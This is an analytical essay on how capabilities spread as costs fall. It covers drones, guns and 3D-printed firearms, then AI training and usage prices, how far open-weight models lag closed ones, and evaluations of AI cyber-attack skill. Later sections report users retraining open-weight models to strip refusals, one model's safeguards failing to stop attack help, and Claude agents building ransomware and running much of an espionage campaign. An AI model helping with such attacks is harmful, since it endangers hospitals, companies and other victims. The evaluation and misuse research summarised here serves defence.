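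They were also right about the drones they studied. France spent about fifteen years trying to develop a long-range surveillance drone before it gave up in 2013 and bought the Reaper. Kreuzer's *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* reviewed ten years of drone use and found that advanced strategic drones had spread little while simpler tactical ones had spread widely. He was checking his own earlier forecasts, but the prices and users in the table fit his conclusion. In 2022 Calcara, the Gillis and two co-authors still argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that the change was smaller than many people thought.

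Forecasts that only advanced drones would matter were wrong. The Reaper stayed expensive, but phone and hobby companies had driven down the price of cameras, batteries, sensors and radios, and people used these parts to build a different weapon that could do some of the same jobs. Kurzweil's trend in information technology helped spread drone warfare, but a chart of military drone prices would not have shown this.

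Organisation still matters even when drones are cheap. Ukraine trains thousands of pilots, repairs drones near the front and keeps changing its designs to get past Russian jamming. A small group can buy the same drone and carry out an attack, but it can't easily sustain thousands of attacks a day.

### Eight hundred years of small arms

Bows and guns have the longest record of any weapon. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, collected data on more than 120 infantry weapons, from a longbow of 1180 to an assault rifle of 2008. They wanted a measure of progress like those behind Moore's law, but no single characteristic worked. Projectile energy, for example, rose and fell over the centuries without any simple pattern.

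They therefore looked for a combination of four characteristics that would follow a regular trend: projectile speed V, effective range D, projectile mass M and rate of fire R. In their preferred version the measure is

F = kV²D^2.35 M^0.61 R^0.39

where k is a constant. A computer chose the exponents and the growth curve together, so that the two matched as closely as possible. Kott and colleagues tried five curves, including the double exponential, which they took from Kurzweil. In the quadratic and cubic versions, the logarithm of F grows with the square or cube of time. BIC is a score that penalises extra parameters, and lower is better.

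| Growth curve | R² | BIC | Average hindcast error | Exponent of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.942 | −303 | 13% | 0.02 |
| Quadratic | 0.955 | −326 | 11% | 0.39 |
| Cubic | 0.950 | −315 | 18% | 0.92 |
| Double exponential | 0.955 | −318 | 11% | 0.37 |
| Two exponentials, joined in 1832 | 0.961 | −334 | 15% | 0.65 |

Kott and colleagues preferred the quadratic curve because it is simple and did best in the hindcasts, although the pair of exponentials fits the whole record better. On the quadratic curve, F rises about 300,000-fold between 1200 and 2015, and its doubling time shortens from about 180 years in 1300 to 22 years in 2015. At Kurzweil's latest rate, computing would improve 300,000-fold in about 24 years.

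This is weak evidence for a law of accelerating progress. Kott and colleagues searched for a measure that gives a regular trend, so it isn't surprising that they found one. Range, speed and rate of fire all rose greatly over the eight centuries, and because the exponents could be chosen freely, some combination was likely to fit a smooth curve. The last column shows how much the definition of progress depends on the curve. The exponential fit gives rate of fire almost no weight, while the cubic fit gives it more weight than any fit gives projectile mass. Kott and colleagues rejected the exponential partly because armies have plainly cared about rate of fire.

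The hindcasts are a better test because they used only data available in 1800 or 1900. But the percentage errors appear to refer to the logarithm of F, and an 11 percent error in a logarithm of 6 means F itself is off by a factor of between four and five. The four characteristics were also chosen in the twenty-first century, by people who knew which ones had turned out to matter.

The larger limitation is that F measures performance, not price or the number of owners. Guns have spread more widely than almost any other weapon. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that the world had about a billion guns, some 85 percent of them owned by civilians. The Kalashnikov rifle, designed in the 1940s, remains one of the most common military weapons. It spread because it was cheap, worked when dirty or poorly made, and lasted for decades, so the number of rifles kept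 growing even when the technology hardly changed.

### 3D-printed firearms

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, an American activist, published plans for a single-shot plastic pistol that could be 3D-printed. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department had them taken down. The files kept circulating, but no wave of shootings with printed pistols followed. The pistol was unreliable, and most Americans who wanted a gun could easily buy a better one.

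Later designs work better and combine printed parts with metal ones. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, rebels who had few other guns used printed carbines, and reportedly relied on them less as they captured military rifles. In Halle, Germany, in 2019, a man attacked a synagogue partly to show that homemade weapons could work. He killed two people, but his guns, some with printed parts, jammed repeatedly. In December 2024, American police arrested a suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, and they said he was carrying a partly printed pistol.

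American police recovered and traced 1,629 suspected homemade guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to the federal firearms bureau. The number doubled about every eighteen months on average, as fast as many computing trends. But it rose only 7 percent from 2022 to 2023, after the government had tightened the rules on gun kits. Many of these guns came from kits and had no printed parts, and police also got better at identifying them. The figures show that a way around gun laws can spread quickly, but also that extrapolating from the first few years would be misleading.

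### What the weapons that spread had in common

| Weapon | Civilian market | Specialised inputs | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | For enrichment, through nuclear power | Weapons-grade material | Years of work |
| Large military drone | Small | Sensors, satellite links | Millions of dollars |
| Small drone | Very large | Few apart from explosives | Hundreds of dollars |
| 3D-printed gun | Large, for printers | Ammunition | A jam or an injured user |
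| Ordinary rifle | Large | Ammunition | Usually a jam |

A civilian market pays for factories and research that no armed group could afford, and it makes such groups harder to pick out among the buyers. Even in nuclear technology, *Zippe's Centrifuges* attributes the wide spread of centrifuges partly to enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s. But the civilian market doesn't supply weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors could still watch for it. A weapon made only from common parts has no comparable material for them to watch for.

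Tolerance of poor workmanship may be the most important of the three for small groups, because it also helps them acquire skill. In 2016 Gilli and Gilli pointed out that the Iraqi air force's first drone strike had hit Iraqi soldiers, and argued that learning by doing takes a lot of time and money. That is true when every mistake destroys an aircraft, but a pilot who can afford to crash fifty drones learns much faster.

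These features come from a handful of cases chosen after the outcomes were known, so they are better treated as questions to ask about a new technology than as a tested rule. They also leave out whether anyone wants the weapon. Kemp's evidence suggests that more states would have built nuclear weapons if their governments had wanted them enough.

Sastry and colleagues contrast nuclear weapons with AI. A bomb design has often not been enough to produce a bomb, because the builder still needs the nuclear material. But once a developer releases a trained AI model, a person with moderate expertise can run it without paying for the enormous amount of computing used to train it.

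## How fast do AI capabilities become cheap and widely available?

Someone who wants an AI capability can train a model that has it, pay to use another organisation's model, or download one that its developer has released. Only training requires a budget comparable to the developer's, so the spread of AI depends on several prices and on what developers choose to release.

### Access and performance

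Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, ask who benefits as training gets cheaper. In their model, an investment of i dollars buys b computing operations, and those operations produce an AI model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the price-performance of hardware, and f_a is the efficiency of algorithms, or how much performance developers get from a given amount of computing. Both improve over time, so the same investment buys better performance every year. Performance can be measured directly, for example by how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Capabilities, such as writing working programs, depend on performance but may appear abruptly as performance rises.

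Cheaper training makes a given level of performance affordable to more actors, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets every actor buy more performance with the same money. Because of this performance effect, the largest investors usually reach new capabilities first.

How long the others have to wait depends on how much smaller their budgets are. Suppose that everyone has the same hardware and algorithms and keeps investing the same amount, as the basic model assumes. If the cost of a given performance falls by a factor of A each year, an actor with 1/R of the leader's budget reaches each capability

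ln R / ln A

years after the leader. An actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget is 3.4 years behind if costs fall 3.9-fold a year, and 6.9 years behind if they fall 1.95-fold. The delay stays the same from one capability to the next, so smaller actors keep gaining new capabilities without ever catching up.

Developers with smaller budgets can catch up where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget now buys almost no advantage. Better performance may also stop being useful for misuse once a model is good enough for the task.

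The model implies that a few large investors will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first and many other actors will reach them later. Governments could therefore learn about most new dangers by requiring a handful of companies to test their models. Those companies could also use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, although Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in every field and give biotechnology as a possible exception. Some powerful models, however, are relatively cheap to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI developed in the same year.

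### How quickly does training get cheaper?

OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The table shows what it would cost to reproduce a $100 million model at three rates of algorithmic progress, assuming that hardware price-performance also improves 1.3-fold a year. (AI chips have recently improved somewhat faster than that.)

| Algorithms improve per year | Total improvement per year | Cost after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
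|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.95-fold | $51 million | $26 million | $3.5 million |
| 3-fold | 3.9-fold | $26 million | $6.6 million | $110,000 |
| 20-fold | 26-fold | $3.8 million | $150,000 | $8 |

If the total rate is halved from 3.9 to 1.95, the model costs $3.5 million after five years instead of $110,000, or 32 times as much. Many university departments could afford the model at $110,000, but far fewer could at the higher price.

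Two examples from Pilz and colleagues are close to the middle row. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

Estimates of the algorithmic part alone vary much more. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. In December 2025 Ho and a different group of colleagues put many benchmarks on a single scale and found a higher rate. Another analysis that month, based on how little computing developers needed to match earlier models, found reductions of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, with an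 overall estimate of about 20-fold.

If the 20-fold rate lasted for five years, people could train their own GPT-4 in 2028 for the price of a sandwich, which is hard to believe. Data from Epoch AI suggest how such high figures arise. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of its R1 model that scored the same on Epoch AI's index of capabilities but took about an eighth as much computing to train. At that rate, the computing needed to reach the same score would fall about 4,000-fold in a year.

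Three months of progress can't explain a gap that large. Some developers train more efficiently than others, and a latecomer can copy published methods or train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation saves a lot of computing, but someone else must first pay to train the stronger model. Latecomers can therefore catch up quickly even if algorithms at the frontier improve more slowly. The rate of catching up matters more for the spread of a capability, though it is unlikely to stay at 20-fold for years.

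Small actors may also gain less than average. Some algorithmic improvements save a much larger share of the computing in big training runs than in small ones. Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost nothing about either for GPT-4. Large training runs also need experienced engineers, whose skill doesn't get cheaper as fast as computing does.

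*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates of algorithmic progress and gives the most weight to one based on the price of running models. That estimate is 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. At the rates in this interval, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost between $7,000 and $11.5 million in five years, even if hardware got no cheaper. The cost falls across the whole range, but the range is too wide to tell whether an individual, or only a company, could soon afford to reproduce a model like GPT-4.

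### The price of using a model

Most people who use AI pay a developer for access to a model rather than training one. They often do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Developers charge by the token, a short chunk of text. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes figures from Stanford's AI Index for the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the first version of ChatGPT. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

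Epoch AI found similar or faster falls in price per token on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other levels of performance, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. The steepest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

But tokens aren't what the customer wants. Newer "reasoning" models write out a long chain of working before they answer, so a model with cheap tokens can still give expensive answers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied the price of tokens by the number each model used to complete a benchmark. They then fitted the equation

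log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes when the score stays the same. They estimated it from models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

The price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The result for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because it was based on only 21 prices. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's: they counted the extra tokens, they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data began in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually rapid early period.

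They also tried to separate the causes. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. When they looked only at open-weight models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense. Closed models got cheaper slightly faster, probably because their sellers had profit margins to cut, and they can't keep cutting those for long.

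Some of the saving also comes from using more computing for training. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, developers can cut the computing needed to run a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much to train it. This makes sense for a company with millions of customers. A small group benefits if it can use the finished model, but would find it harder to train one.

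### Does the price keep falling at the same rate?

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a longer series in *The Plunging Price of Thought* in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, their main result was that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At each date, they took the cheapest model that could reach that level and counted all the tokens it used.

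Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model answered about 81 percent of the questions correctly at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question, roughly 725 times less.

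A price that falls 13-fold a year drops by a factor of 100,000 in four and a half years. At the rates Farmer and Lafond collected, the same drop would take 14 years for DNA sequencing and 23 for transistors. Emberson and Roodman's comparison gives AI a rate four times that of DNA sequencing and six times that of computing, measured on a logarithmic scale. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that their AI series starts only in 2023 and their computing series stops in 2001. A technology's first few years may not be typical, so comparing three years with several decades favors AI.

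The cost of an AI capability also falls more slowly as the capability gets older. Averaged over five benchmarks, the cost fell by 66 percent a quarter (75-fold a year) when a level of performance was new and by 32 percent a quarter (less than 5-fold a year) two years later. If the decline slows steadily over those two years, a capability becomes about 350 times cheaper, compared with 5,600 times at the initial rate. The fall is therefore not strictly exponential, because it flattens out on a logarithmic scale.

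Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors arrive, though they did not test this. The pattern helps explain why Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest science scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. It is also a reason not to assume that the rate of price decline for a new capability will continue for five or ten years.

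### A much slower estimate

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses the methods of official price statistics and gets a far lower figure. The list prices of individual models fell only about 7 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. That measure misses improvements in quality, because developers usually release a better model at a similar price instead of cutting the price of an existing one. Zhu therefore combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability and estimated that the list price per token at a given level of capability fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent.

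| Source | What it measures at fixed performance | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token | 9-fold to 900-fold | 1 to 4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of completing a benchmark | 5-fold to 10-fold | 4 to 5 months |
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost per question | 13-fold | 3 months |
| Zhu | List price per token across the market | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

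Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measure. Zhu measures what sellers charge across the whole market, including for models that a buyer seeking the lowest price would never choose, while the other studies mainly measure the cheapest way to reach a given score. The studies also cover different periods. Half of the decline in Zhu's index happened in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 arrived, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also tracked the cheapest models at each level of capability, and even their prices fell more slowly than in the other studies.

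The benchmarks are another problem. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test seemed to work differently for newer models, which would happen if their questions had leaked into the training data. Leaving out those six hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it slows the estimated price decline to about 30 percent a year. If developers train their models for well-known tests, all four studies overstate how quickly useful ability gets cheaper.

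Zhu's data can't show whether the price of a completed task has fallen. The number of tokens each model uses comes from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study. So Zhu's result neither confirms nor contradicts the 13-fold fall.

A small group that wants a particular capability would look for the cheapest model that has it, and would care about the cost of the task. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Emberson and Roodman are therefore more relevant here. Even at Zhu's lower figure of 30 percent a year, the price would halve in about two years, which is faster than for most of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's collection.

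A low API price does not by itself give people a dangerous capability, because the developer can still refuse some requests, watch for suspicious ones and close a customer's account. None of these controls works once people can run the model on their own computers.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it without supervision. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can train a downloaded model further and weaken those refusals. Pilz and colleagues stress that the release is irreversible, since the developer can't recall the copies.

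The best open-weight models are usually a few months behind the best closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025.

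Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates the method. It was released on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 on the index. Closed models had passed that score by 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind. However, the uncertainty interval for its score runs from 148 to 159. At the bottom of that range it would be weaker than GPT-5, and at the top it would almost equal GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later.

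The delay looks longer when we estimate it from the gap in capability. Open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining eight points would take about seven months. The two estimates probably differ in part because the frontier rises in jumps, so the first closed model to beat a given score may have beaten it by a wide margin.

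yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, makes a similar distinction using another index. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, with a score of 51. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A delay of a few months can therefore leave a substantial difference in ability.

General benchmarks may also make the delay look too short. Open-weight models tend to do relatively worse on private tests, which developers can't train for, and the delay on those tests can be nearly twice as long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a delay of about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

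But even seven months is much shorter than the delays in Pilz and colleagues' basic model, where an actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits more than three years. That model leaves out open-weight releases, which spare users the cost of training.

### Running a model at home

Running a model is harder than downloading it, because its parameters have to fit in the computer's memory. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, which take up about 118 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. A top gaming graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. People without suitable hardware can rent it, but the rental company may keep records or ask who they are.

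Smaller models fit on one graphics card, and they have improved quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that ran on consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the frontier. So an organisation with good servers might have an open-weight equivalent four months after a closed model appears, and a hobbyist might have one within about a year.

This estimate comes from benchmarks of fairly short questions, and small models may be further behind on work that takes hours or requires a lot of knowledge. The estimate is also more than a year old, and frontier models have since become much better at long tasks. The 2025 result doesn't show how well models that run on a home computer can keep up with them.

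### The rising cost of the frontier

Reaching the frontier has become more expensive, while older capabilities have become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier language models has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

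Rising investment lengthens the time it takes for anyone training a model from scratch to catch up with the leader's models. If the cost of training a model to a given performance falls 3.9-fold a year, an actor whose budget stays at one hundredth of the leader's current budget could match today's best models in 3.4 years. But if the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year, that actor could match the models the leader trains two years from now only 5.2 years after they are trained. Each further year of growth adds about eleven months to the delay.

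The newest models can also be expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got larger and did more reasoning. About half of the improvement over time on the science test came with higher spending per run. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

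AI may still be affordable for long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has studied whether AI agents are getting more expensive per hour of work, notes that testers sometimes spend many times more than a model needs, so their total spending is a poor guide to the necessary cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the length of task models could complete grew just as fast when their cost had to stay below a fixed fraction of a human worker's as it did without a limit. The longest tasks that models complete may be unusually cheap ones, but high costs at the frontier don't seem to have slowed progress much.

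Such costs may keep a new capability away from small groups for a while, but the price studies suggest that the costs fall quickly. At the average rate Emberson and Roodman found, a task that costs $3,000 when only the best model can do it would cost about $230 a year later and about $18 after two years.

### Who gets the strongest models?

A low price does not make a capability available to people the developer refuses to serve. Developers have usually sold access to their best models to anyone who could pay, but in 2026 they began to withhold more. In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get full access to those capabilities, and the generally available version refuses advanced cyber requests. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI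 had shelved the planned public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

Both decisions created a gap between what AI could do and what the public could buy, for reasons unrelated to the cost of running the model. A price chart would not show this gap, though it may not last long. By November, Epoch AI was testing a still newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own office work.

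A restriction by one company protects the public only until another company releases an equally capable model. If open-weight developers stay four to seven months behind and keep publishing, a restriction delays wide availability by roughly that long. The delay might be longer if those developers depend on the leading models, for example by training on their answers, because a model that few people can use is harder to copy in this way. Pilz and colleagues warn that states, competitors or major terrorist groups might try to steal the parameters of a leading model, which would give the thief immediate access.

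The supply of open-weight models also depends on a few companies, which can decide to stop releasing them. Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 in 2023, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available through an API. It lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way, although Alibaba had released the parameters of Qwen3-235B less than a year earlier. If the companies that can afford to stay near the frontier stopped publishing their best models, the four-month delay could grow to years even if the price of computing stayed the same.

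## Has AI made less skilled attackers more capable in cyberspace?

Cyber attacks should be the strongest case for the argument that falling costs give more people dangerous capabilities. Software costs almost nothing to copy, attackers need no restricted materials, and they often lose only time when an attempt fails. But most would-be attackers lack skill, so AI's effect depends largely on whether it can supply that skill and whether unskilled people can use it.

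### How long a task can a model complete?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. One of its measures is the length of task that a model can complete on its own. Testers give the model self-contained hacking exercises and estimate how long each would take a human expert. They have timed experts on more than a third of the exercises. They then work out the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes of expert work.

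According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate gives an 8-fold increase and the second a 34-fold increase. Two models AISI tested in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

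This looks like the shrinking doubling time that Kurzweil claimed for computing, but two models are too few to establish it. AISI fits an exponential to the results but says the fit is neither a forecast nor a fixed law. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from software tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

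The test is now almost too easy to measure the newest models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so it can compare models over time. Without that limit, the success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a task length.

In a harder AISI test, models attack simulated company networks. One network requires 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16 steps on average. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed this network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

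These networks are easier to attack than many real ones because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but does not conclude that it could break into well-defended ones. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that attacking agents succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time on simulated networks without defenders, and proposes adding AI defenders that respond during the attack.

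The missing defenders matter less for an attacker who doesn't care whom they attack. A spy who wants one ministry's files has to get past that ministry's defences, but a criminal who wants money can look for the weakest of thousands of companies. The results are therefore more worrying for small organisations with poor security than for governments and banks.

### The open-weight gap in cyber skills

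Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but an open-weight model may eventually match it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that open-weight models can complete tasks about a third to half as long as those the best closed models can complete.

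The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. The table compares each with the closed model it roughly matched on the short exercises. The costs are averages over tasks that both models solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Delay | Cost per task, open-weight | Cost per task, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

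A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the 32-step network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, and GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 only up to step 11. AISI can't tell whether models get stuck because they lack a particular cyber skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

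AISI warns that its estimate doesn't show whether open-weight developers will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and that it doesn't cover capabilities outside cyber. A first test came within weeks, when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its parameters. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that it was better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Open-weight models are still improving, but by July they had not caught up with the April jump. The gap has not necessarily widened, because a delay of 4 to 7 months would mean they catch up between August and November.

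Closed models with few restrictions could give less skilled attackers advanced cyber capabilities sooner. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics of Anthropic's claims point to GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

### Novices with and without AI

A capable model might still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask it. The best evidence on this is a randomised trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish.

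AI made little measurable difference to how many people completed an attack. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimated effects of AI were generally not statistically significant. A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. With forty novices in each group, for example, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates would be around 20 points.

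The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI taught them some basics or encouraged them to keep going. If so, AI could increase the number of people who try to become attackers even if it doesn't make any of them much better at it. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40 percent of that half needed three or more follow-ups.

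The trial's results became outdated within months. In April 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer instead of only giving advice. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no real cyber knowledge, and intervened only when it got stuck.

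Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what novices could not do in 2025. This is plausible for these challenges, but the researchers ran the agent themselves and did not test novices. A real criminal must also choose a victim, avoid being noticed and make money from the attack. The April test therefore shows that the skill needed for the technical part has fallen sharply, but not how many more people could commit the whole crime.

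Earlier, Meta had tested its Llama 3 model on 62 employees, half of them security experts, and found no significant uplift. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that each participant worked for an hour with only a search engine, then for another hour with the model as well. This design is weaker than RAND's because the hour with AI always came second, so practice alone could have improved the results.

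Results from hacking competitions are less consistent. In NeuroGrid, a three-day contest, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73 percent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the others, and that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contest, reporting that elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less skilled teams with AI did worse.

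The two accounts may use different measures, but neither can establish how AI affects novices. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the AI teams may have been more skilled to begin with, and a team's final rank depends partly on its use of AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 2,299 messages between competitors and an AI assistant. Many teams eventually handed it whole tasks, which worked better for experts because they gave clearer and more technical instructions. Better agents may reduce this advantage, since RAND's agent needed very little instruction.

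### Who has misused AI?

Real attacks can show whether people outside the laboratory are gaining new abilities. The losses from cyber attack depend on four quantities:

losses = attackers × attacks per attacker × success rate × average loss

A tool raises losses by the same amount whether it doubles the number of attackers or the number of attacks each existing attacker makes. Only an increase in the number of attackers would support the claim that more people are gaining the capability.

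Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes the clearest case of a novice, a criminal with only basic coding skills who used Claude to make ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that the criminal sold it for $400 to $1,200 and apparently depended on AI to develop it. Unskilled criminals could already buy ransomware, but this one could make and sell it. The same investigation found North Korean workers who could not write basic code but used Claude to get and keep jobs at technology companies. They too did something they couldn't do before, but a state backed their scheme.

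Other cases involve larger operations. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes a 2025 extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had carried out much of an espionage campaign by itself. Anthropic calls the campaign GTG-1002 and attributed it to a state-sponsored group. GTG-1002 is good evidence that AI agents can attack real targets, but weak evidence about actors with fewer resources, because a state can hire skilled people and pay for the software that directs the agents.

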